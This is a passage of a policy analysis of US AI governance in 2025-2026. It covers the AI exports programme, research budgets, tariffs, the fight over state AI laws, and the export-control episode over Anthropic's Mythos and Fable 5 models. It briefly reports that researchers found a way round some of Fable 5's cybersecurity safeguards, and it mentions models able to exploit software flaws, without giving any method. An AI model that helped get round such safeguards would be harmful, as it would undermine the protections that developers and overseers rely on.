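Exports were central to the plan, and on the day he released it, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. The department announced the programme on the 90th day, 21 October 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

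The idea was for groups of companies to offer AI as a "full-stack" package of chips and servers, data systems, models, security and applications, which the government would help to sell. The Department of Commerce took applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026 (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports*, 2026). It received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026).

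By the audit's cut-off on 27 August, thirteen months after Trump's order, the programme had an office, a set of rules and applications to consider, but the department had not publicly named any priority package. Two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, had organised themselves to finance exports, though the auditors found no public commitment of money to any selected package.

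On 16 November 2026, the department named the first 33 packages in the scheme, which it by then called the American SI Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats offer the winners' packages to foreign governments from a "menu", that BIS reviews the winners' export applications faster, and that officials refer them to federal lenders first. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

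A place on the menu does not guarantee a company any sales, and those it makes may have happened without the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the programme could become "a vehicle for green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If its next foreign customer would have signed without Washington's help, the programme will not have increased the American share of the market through that sale.

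The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* makes a longer-term case for the programme, arguing that countries that adopt American technology also adopt American standards. It also calls for strict security rules to keep chips from reaching adversaries. The International Trade Administration likewise said the programme's purpose was to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. By that reasoning, public money and diplomatic effort should go first to countries where a Chinese supplier might otherwise win. The list of 33 packages cannot show whether they will, but the contracts might once companies sign them.

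The largest announced sales have come from bargaining with individual governments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, after earlier agreements with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. These deals do serve the plan's aim of spreading American technology.

The State Department runs a parallel effort called Pax Silica, a set of agreements with partner countries on the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. At its second summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunities. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the department added a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials. The 35 signatures suggest that the United States has willing partners, though signing does not oblige a country to buy anything.

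### Did the government pay for its aim?

Budgets, visas and tariffs are better evidence of the administration's priorities than a published plan, because the administration had to choose between the AI race and other things it wanted when setting them.

The White House wrote that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments, and that the AI era will require more scientific and engineering research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of that research at universities. In May 2025, Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that Trump wanted to cut the NSF's budget by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, while keeping its spending on AI and quantum technology level. Congress rejected that cut and gave the NSF 124% more than Trump had requested, which was 3% less than the year before, according to the Congressional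 Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

That request came before the plan, so the April 2026 request is a fairer test. In it, the administration asked for nearly the same cut again. The table combines figures from the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing briefing. The table also covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of CAISI.

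| Millions of dollars | Enacted for 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, regular budget | 8,750 | 3,963 | −4,787 |
| NIST, total | 1,847 | 854 | −993 |
| NIST work on AI | 56 | 73 | +17 |
| NIST work on quantum technology | 90 | 62 | −28 |
| NIST work on biotechnology | 57 | 38 | −19 |

About two-thirds of the NIST cut comes from removing one-off projects that Congress had added for 2026. Without those, the reduction is $330 million, or 28%. The administration also protected AI funding as the totals shrank. It asked for $27 million for CAISI, more than double the previous amount, with 34 new staff for AI work. Its NSF request includes $655 million for AI, about a sixth of the foundation's regular budget.

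So officials favoured AI over other sciences, as the race reading predicts, but AI research draws on people and ideas from the rest of science. According to the House committee's briefing, NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in both computer science and mathematics in 2024. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the proposed cuts affect every NSF directorate. A government trying to stay ahead for decades would be reluctant to halve the budget that trains its future researchers. Congress may limit the cuts again. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a 20% cut.

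The plan's recommendations do not mention skilled immigration. Two months after publishing it, Trump issued a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa petition for a skilled worker living abroad. Fees had previously come to a few thousand dollars. The government later exempted people already in the country who were changing their visa status, which spared many foreign graduates of American universities. Leading AI companies can afford the fee for a researcher they badly want, but start-ups and universities often cannot, even though the White House had named start-ups and academics as people it wanted to help. With the fee, Trump put another of the plan's principles, that American workers come first, ahead of recruiting talent for the AI race.

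Trump exempted servers and chips from his general import tariffs in April 2025, and the 25% tariff on advanced chips imposed in January 2026 does not apply to chips for American data centres. But he doubled the tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50% in June 2025 and imposed a 50% tariff on many copper products in August, the month after the plan. Data centres need these metals for their frames, cables, cooling systems and transformers. The tariffs may eventually bring more metal production back to the United States, but in the meantime they raise the cost of the building boom the White House wants.

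The White House conceded that American electricity capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly expanded its grid. The Department of Energy offered about $1.9 billion for transmission line upgrades, and federal regulators ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Other decisions reduced supply. A tax law of July 2025 phased out credits for new wind and solar plants, and in August the Interior Department halted work on Revolution Wind, a 704-megawatt wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. A judge let construction resume a month later. The plan favours power stations that can run at any hour, and data centres need steady power, so opposing wind subsidies is at least consistent with it. Stopping a nearly finished wind farm during a shortage is much harder to reconcile with a race for dominance.

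BIS is a partial exception to this pattern. The export recommendations depend on it, and two months after the plan, CNAS (2025) described it as "chronically understaffed and underfunded" and too small to catch smugglers before the chips had gone. The administration asked for a large increase and Congress approved a smaller one, raising the bureau's 2026 budget by 23% to $235 million, roughly the price of 8,000 H200s. In the first months of the year, the bureau approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to China, and it also has to monitor exports of many other goods.

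### Slow work and contrary decisions

Defenders of the administration can reply that every large plan is carried out unevenly, and for infrastructure they are right. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, with tens of billions of dollars for chip factories, and the Commerce Department took more than two years to finalise the first award. That delay did not mean the act lacked a purpose. It would also be unfair to judge the Action Plan's power lines after 13 months, particularly since the White House had no new money for its recommendations.

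Completing paperwork on time is also weak evidence that a government is serious about a policy. Biden's White House announced in October 2024 that agencies had completed more than 100 actions under his executive order on AI, all on time. Many of those actions were reports and guidance. Trump's officials also met their one firm deadline for the export programme, but then took over a year to choose any packages.

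The reply works less well for decisions the administration made quickly and in the opposite direction. The administration twice proposed cutting university research, rather than running out of time to protect it. The visa fee and the metal tariffs each took a presidential signature. These choices may have been right for other reasons, such as the deficit, wages or the steel industry, but they show that winning the race was one of several aims and that the others often took priority.

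### How the plan scores on the five tests

The plan's programmes for permits, procurement, exports and model evaluations all moved towards wider use of American AI. They conflicted with what the rest of the government was doing, and the chip licences for China contradicted the plan's promise to deny adversaries advanced chips. Overall, this record supports the race reading more than the chip sales alone would, but mainly a version in which the United States is competing for market share outside China.

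The steps were small, which favours Lindblom's account. Officials announced a goal and then listed means, which resembles his root method, but they did not rank the values at stake or compare alternatives. Agencies then mostly extended what already existed. FAST-41 dates from 2015, the Energy Department had begun its search for sites before the plan, and CAISI grew out of Biden's institute. The administration did not ask Congress for a programme on the scale of the CHIPS Act, as it might have if it believed it was in a contest for global dominance.

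When the goal of leading in AI conflicted with spending cuts, the protection of American workers or the interests of the metals industry, the administration put those first. The goal prevailed where it was cheap, as in CAISI's extra $16 million, or where large companies wanted the same thing, as in the exemption for servers. These choices look more like a fixed order of priorities than drift, because Trump had campaigned on smaller budgets, less immigration and higher tariffs before the plan. Drift would, however, produce similar results.

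Agencies cooperated more on the export programme than they had on chips for China. The Commerce and State Departments and the federal lenders all took part. In mid-November 2026, however, the Commerce Department named its first 33 packages within a day of releasing the Bureau of Industry and Security's new licence requirements for five growing markets. The packages and the requirements can be reconciled, since American companies are largely exempt from the requirements, and the plan had already called for closer monitoring of countries where buyers are likely to divert chips.

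The race reading is clearest in explaining what triggered the decisions. Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, the plan called for an export programme, and the Commerce Department launched one by the deadline. No scandal or summit prompted it. The research budget counts against that reading, because the administration requested almost the same amount for the National Science Foundation before it declared a race for global dominance ($3.9 billion) as it did afterwards ($3.96 billion).

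## Federal deregulation and the fight over state AI laws

The Trump administration began with deregulation, which costs a government far less than funding research or building a power line. On its first day, it removed the main federal requirements for AI developers. It then tried to remove the states' requirements too, which proved much harder because a president has little direct power over state law.

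### What Biden required of developers

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one section placed duties on companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

The duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could, for example, evade human control or help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held a model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

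Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Such a cluster would take almost 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak, and about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

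These were reporting duties, and developers did not need permission to train or release anything. A company whose model gave good advice on biological weapons in testing had to disclose the result, but this section did not stop it from selling the model.

Competition with China played a smaller part in the order than in Biden's chip controls. Biden wrote that rapid progress in AI "compels the United States to lead", but also that leadership meant building safeguards and promoting them to other nations, "including our competitors". His eight guiding principles do not mention China. In the provision most relevant to China, he directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Hine's view that Biden's AI policy was founded on countering China therefore fits the chip rules much better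 than it fits this order.

### The revocation and its reasons

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 in paragraph (ggg) of Executive Order 14148, far down a list of Biden's actions (US Code notes, CounselStack). He gave his AI rationale three days later in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), where he made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called certain existing policies barriers to innovation. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. He also ordered the work that became the AI Action Plan.

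Executive Order 14179 does not mention China either, and it does not identify any barrier that Biden's reporting duties had created. The Republican platform of July 2024 gives a better idea of the motive. It promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Republicans had thus planned the revocation in advance, as a strategy requires, but the platform did not present it as a way of beating China. An ordinary change of party explains the decision just as well as the race with China does.

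### Two failures in Congress

After the revocation, state laws were the main source of AI-specific duties for American developers. The administration and its allies wanted preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can write preemption into a statute, but a president cannot create it with an executive order. Courts can also infer it, for example when nobody could obey both the state law and the federal one.

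In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority, but its rules require the contents to affect the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore changed the ban to require states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted a share of new broadband money.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the removal after abandoning a compromise with Ted Cruz that she thought would leave children and musicians unprotected. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Still, he had failed to win a majority in a chamber where his party held 53 of 100 seats.

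The Senate vote also doesn't show that senators were indifferent to China. A senator could want to beat China and still doubt that state AI laws were an obstacle, particularly since Chinese companies that serve customers in California must obey California law too. State laws weaken the American position in a race only if they slow development itself.

Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" on social media, but congressional negotiators left preemption out of the bill.

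### An order that depended on a list

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after the second failure. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to the race much more directly than the January order did. It describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", though it still does not name China, and argues that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

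The order also makes the practical argument that a "patchwork" of 50 sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups. That is a reasonable concern. A small company that sells hiring software nationwide may have to satisfy several definitions of discrimination and several disclosure rules, while a large competitor can spread the legal costs over many more customers.

Because Trump could not cancel the state laws himself, he told agencies to use lawsuits, federal money and existing federal laws against them. WLF (2026), a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom for the Washington Legal Foundation, tracks what the agencies had done by 22 June 2026. The last column of the table adds two later or separate steps from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

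| Who | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No list by 22 June |
| Commerce Department | Deny listed states broadband money not needed for building networks | 11 March 2026 | No notice by 22 June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft for public comment on 1 July |
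| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still waiting for the list on 22 June |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Framework published on 20 March |

Much of the design depended on the Commerce Department's list. Without it, the department could not say which states would lose money, and the countdown to the communications commission's deadline never started. The threat to withhold funds also had a legal weakness, because Congress had created the broadband programme and set its conditions. Trump acknowledged this by telling the department to act "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

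The FTC was given the theory to develop that a state requires deception when it forces a developer to alter a model's truthful output, and that federal law must prevail because it forbids companies to deceive consumers. The theory depends on showing that a state law requires false output. Courts also need not adopt it, since a policy statement only explains how an agency reads a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law. The draft policy statement's main example was a Colorado law that the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

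### Colorado and Minnesota

Trump's order mentioned only Colorado's law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The state passed the law in 2024, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It covered AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring. Developers and users of those systems had to disclose information and guard against discrimination.

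Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department argued that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but permitted discrimination meant to increase diversity. One official called the law "woke DEI ideology", and another said that success in the AI race depended on removing barriers to innovation.

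Colorado's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement of the law. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

WLF counts this as the task force's first victory. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* is more cautious. It notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and that the department's complaint did not argue that the law interfered with interstate commerce, one of the grounds Trump had suggested. No court ruled on the constitutional argument before Colorado replaced the law.

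It is also unclear how much the federal government changed the outcome. On the day the government intervened, the law firm Cooley (2026) was already describing a proposed rewrite of Colorado's law that would drop the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Colorado politicians had been uneasy about the law for some time and had postponed it once. The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat they had already begun.

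In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the federal government's view without making the government a party to the case.

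The choice of these cases fits the administration's opposition to diversity policies and xAI's own legal priorities better than it fits a race for AI supremacy. Neither law limits how companies train their most capable models, and stopping Minnesotans from making fake nudes gives China no obvious advantage. The department may have joined these suits because they were already available, and a precedent won against one state might later help against others. But the equal protection argument in Colorado would be of little use against a law that only required safety reports.

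In November 2026 the Justice Department moved the unit that sues states into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which also leads prosecutions of AI crimes (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). On 3 December the task force issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI (Justice Department, 2026, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*). Trump had ordered a unit whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state laws, and within a year it was part of a body that also polices the industry. This is not necessarily a change of mind, since Attorney General Todd Blanche had opposed new AI laws in September because he thought existing ones were enough (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). But companies must now meet federal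 prosecutors' expectations as well as the states' rules.

### The states that went ahead

California had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), so it had the most to lose from preemption. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

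New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

California thus restored part of what Trump had revoked, including the same computing threshold. Biden's order had required developers to report privately to the federal government, whereas the state laws make them publish their safety plans. The two states' laws also weaken the patchwork argument where it matters most for a race, because their rules are similar and the heaviest duties fall on large companies that can easily afford to comply, not on start-ups.

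Trump's order did not discourage other states much either. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

State officials can also act against AI companies without AI-specific laws. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the suits rely on state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. A federal law that preempted only AI-specific state laws would not stop such suits, and one broad enough to stop them would have to interfere with ordinary consumer protection.

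### What Congress might still pass

The National Policy Framework of March 2026 recommended that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and adopt a minimally burdensome national standard. The recommendations changed no law, but members of Congress responded with several proposals. Blackburn, who had led the removal of the moratorium, circulated a draft that would override conflicting state laws. In 2025, she had objected to preempting state laws without federal protections to replace them.

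In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more explicit trade. Their draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, states could not regulate the development of models for three years, though they could still regulate how models are used. A commission of House Democrats said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

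Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast describes a clause that would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California and New York regulate two of these areas. The bill would preserve general laws, protections for minors, and rules for companies and people who use AI.

Democrats won the House in November, and on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force. The White House wants something closer to a ceiling, which would bar states from going further than federal law. A floor could leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force wherever they are stricter, so it would not produce a single standard. It would also lead to disputes over which law is stricter when, for instance, one requires faster reports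 and the other more detailed ones.

By the end of November, Congress had passed no preemption law. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to introduce it again. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavier regulation but points out that Trump can veto it. He hopes the threat of a veto will force a light-touch compromise. Deadlock seems at least as likely, and it would leave the state laws in force.

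Some of the demand for a federal law comes from the states themselves. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September to regulate AI development comprehensively. The White House also wants a national law, but mainly to limit regulation.

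### Who had the strategy?

For almost two years, the executive branch consistently opposed AI regulation. It revoked the federal duties, supported preemption in Congress, ordered agencies to act against state laws and sided with a company that was suing over them. We would expect this under both versions of the race reading, but also from industry influence or ordinary Republican dislike of regulation. The main exception is the federal review of new models before their release, which began in 2026.

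The proposals to Congress became narrower, from a ten-year ban on most state AI laws to a three-year ban on rules for model development and finally to a bar on new duties in three areas. Each new version dealt with an objection that had hurt the previous one. Legislators who disagreed about AI were searching for terms they could all accept, which is the method Lindblom described.

In his December order, Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, government purchasing, or AI data centres, apart from general permitting reforms. Exempting child safety laws does little to slow American AI. But the Action Plan had treated the shortage of data centres and power as a major obstacle, and a state can delay American AI more by blocking a data centre than by asking for a safety plan. In exempting data centre laws, Trump put local control over land and electricity ahead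 of the race for AI dominance, perhaps because many Republican voters also object to data centres near their homes.

The agencies cooperated poorly. The Justice Department acted on time, but the Commerce Department held up both its own funding notice and the Federal Communications Commission. Commerce's failure to produce a list of state laws is hard to blame on Congress or the courts. Chinese progress did not trigger the main decisions either. The revocation followed a presidential inauguration, and the December order followed two defeats in Congress.

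The American government as a whole had no consistent policy on rules for developers. A divided system can still have a strategy, even though the president, Congress and 50 states answer to different voters. The CHIPS Act passed with votes from both parties, and such a law can commit several branches to one aim for years. The executive can also act alone under powers Congress has already given it, as Biden did with chip controls.

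On state AI laws, Congress has neither agreed on a national standard nor given the president the power to impose one. Trump could have a strategy for the executive branch, but he could not make the whole country follow it. Anyone who reads the Action Plan as a description of US AI policy will therefore be wrong about the rules developers face in California.

Lindblom would not have found this alarming, and the similarity between the California and New York laws is a modest example of his theory of mutual adjustment. The theory fits relations between Washington and the states less well, because the two sides have mostly tried to defeat each other. They came closest to mutual adjustment in Colorado, where the state made nearly all the changes.

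## Export controls on American AI models in 2026

For more than a year, the Trump administration removed federal requirements on AI developers and tried to stop states from imposing their own. Then, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request.

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It instead gave access to the government and to a small group of firms that make critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

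### The quarrel over Mythos

Officials could not agree on a response. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, which relays a Politico report, describes three camps. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but kept his influence, wanted hardly any rules, to help American companies stay ahead of China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stronger barriers around models like Mythos to keep China from getting them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to show new models to the government first, but did not want to require it.

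Agencies also competed for the work. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department wanted to keep model testing at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while the intelligence agencies wanted to take charge. Bessent led much of the response because he feared what Mythos could do to the financial sector. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and Wiles rebuked him on social media.

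Meanwhile, according to Kahn, the White House was already blocking Anthropic from giving more companies access to its Mythos model. It did not scrutinise OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same way, although tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute found that model almost as capable.

By May, officials had drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, and the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan, but he then called Trump and argued against it. So did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start.

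Trump told reporters that the executive order might "get in the way of that lead" over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who gave a simpler explanation, that he "just hates regulation". Trump's stated reason fits the view that the US was racing for dominance, but it came from people with a commercial interest in avoiding review. A voluntary scheme would also have delayed only the companies that joined it, unless officials later made it compulsory, as Sacks feared they would.

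Some of Trump's supporters wanted much more. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had asked him that week to require government tests and approval before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so its figure may be somewhat high.

On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that cancelling the order would not keep the government out of AI. They argued that when a serious cyber threat appeared, the White House would have no orderly process and would improvise one under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". What they predicted happened 17 days later.

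### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, noted that the revision cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted.

The order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), requires the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and protects military networks, to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. A developer can ask whether a model it is building scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure,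 then have time to repair their systems. Trump gave agencies 60 days to work out the details.

The order grants no power to stop a release, and one clause rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not have required a licence anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme misses any developer that declines to take part, and that Trump had provided no new money.

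The order was a small step because CAISI already had testing agreements with leading developers. It mostly added a schedule, a classified test and more agencies.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government received a report about it.

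At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS usually controls exports through published rules that apply to everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, naming customers in China that might be involved in weapons programmes. Public rules often followed.

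Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, whatever their country. This included foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export". The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The requirement applied at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it therefore had to switch off both models for everyone. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since Americans lost access as well. But the practical problem was real, because a billing address doesn't show a customer's nationality,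 and even an American company with a Glasswing account may employ foreign engineers.

### Can using a model count as an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

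Both were difficult to apply to Fable 5. When someone in London asks a model a question, the model stays on the company's servers and only the answer travels. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The bill on remote access that the House of Representatives passed would give BIS power over such use, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power. (The November 2026 rule on rented computing power avoids the problem by requiring licences for the chips instead.)

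Commerce had also never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered models' weights, but not the models. Mayer Brown accepted that foreign spies might want a model with these abilities, but found no precedent for using that risk to require licences for every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, partly on the grounds that it exceeded the government's authority.

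### What Anthropic and the government said

Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, that officials had described the evidence only orally, and that the reported technique revealed minor flaws which other public models could also find. After more testing, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find them. It argued that no company could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to all of them. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

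The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the contact, S&P Global (2026) reports. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

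Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place, and said that none was required. The Commerce Department can issue an "is informed" letter without formal agreement from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, so it could impose a worldwide ban on its own. A company applying for a licence to export despite the ban would have needed agreement from all four departments.

Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, but officials did not publish a technical assessment contradicting its account. The company also says that CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers did not share the alarm, at least by the end of June. It is not known whether they had seen the Amazon report before Lutnick signed the letter.

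### How the models came back

Lutnick eased the controls two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and kept the right to change the list at any time. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models.

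| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | A few Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone | Not released |
| 26 June | Offline | Approved American organisations | Preview for a small group of partners |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion | Preview continues |
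| 8 July | Available worldwide | No further change reported | Administration clears a broad launch |

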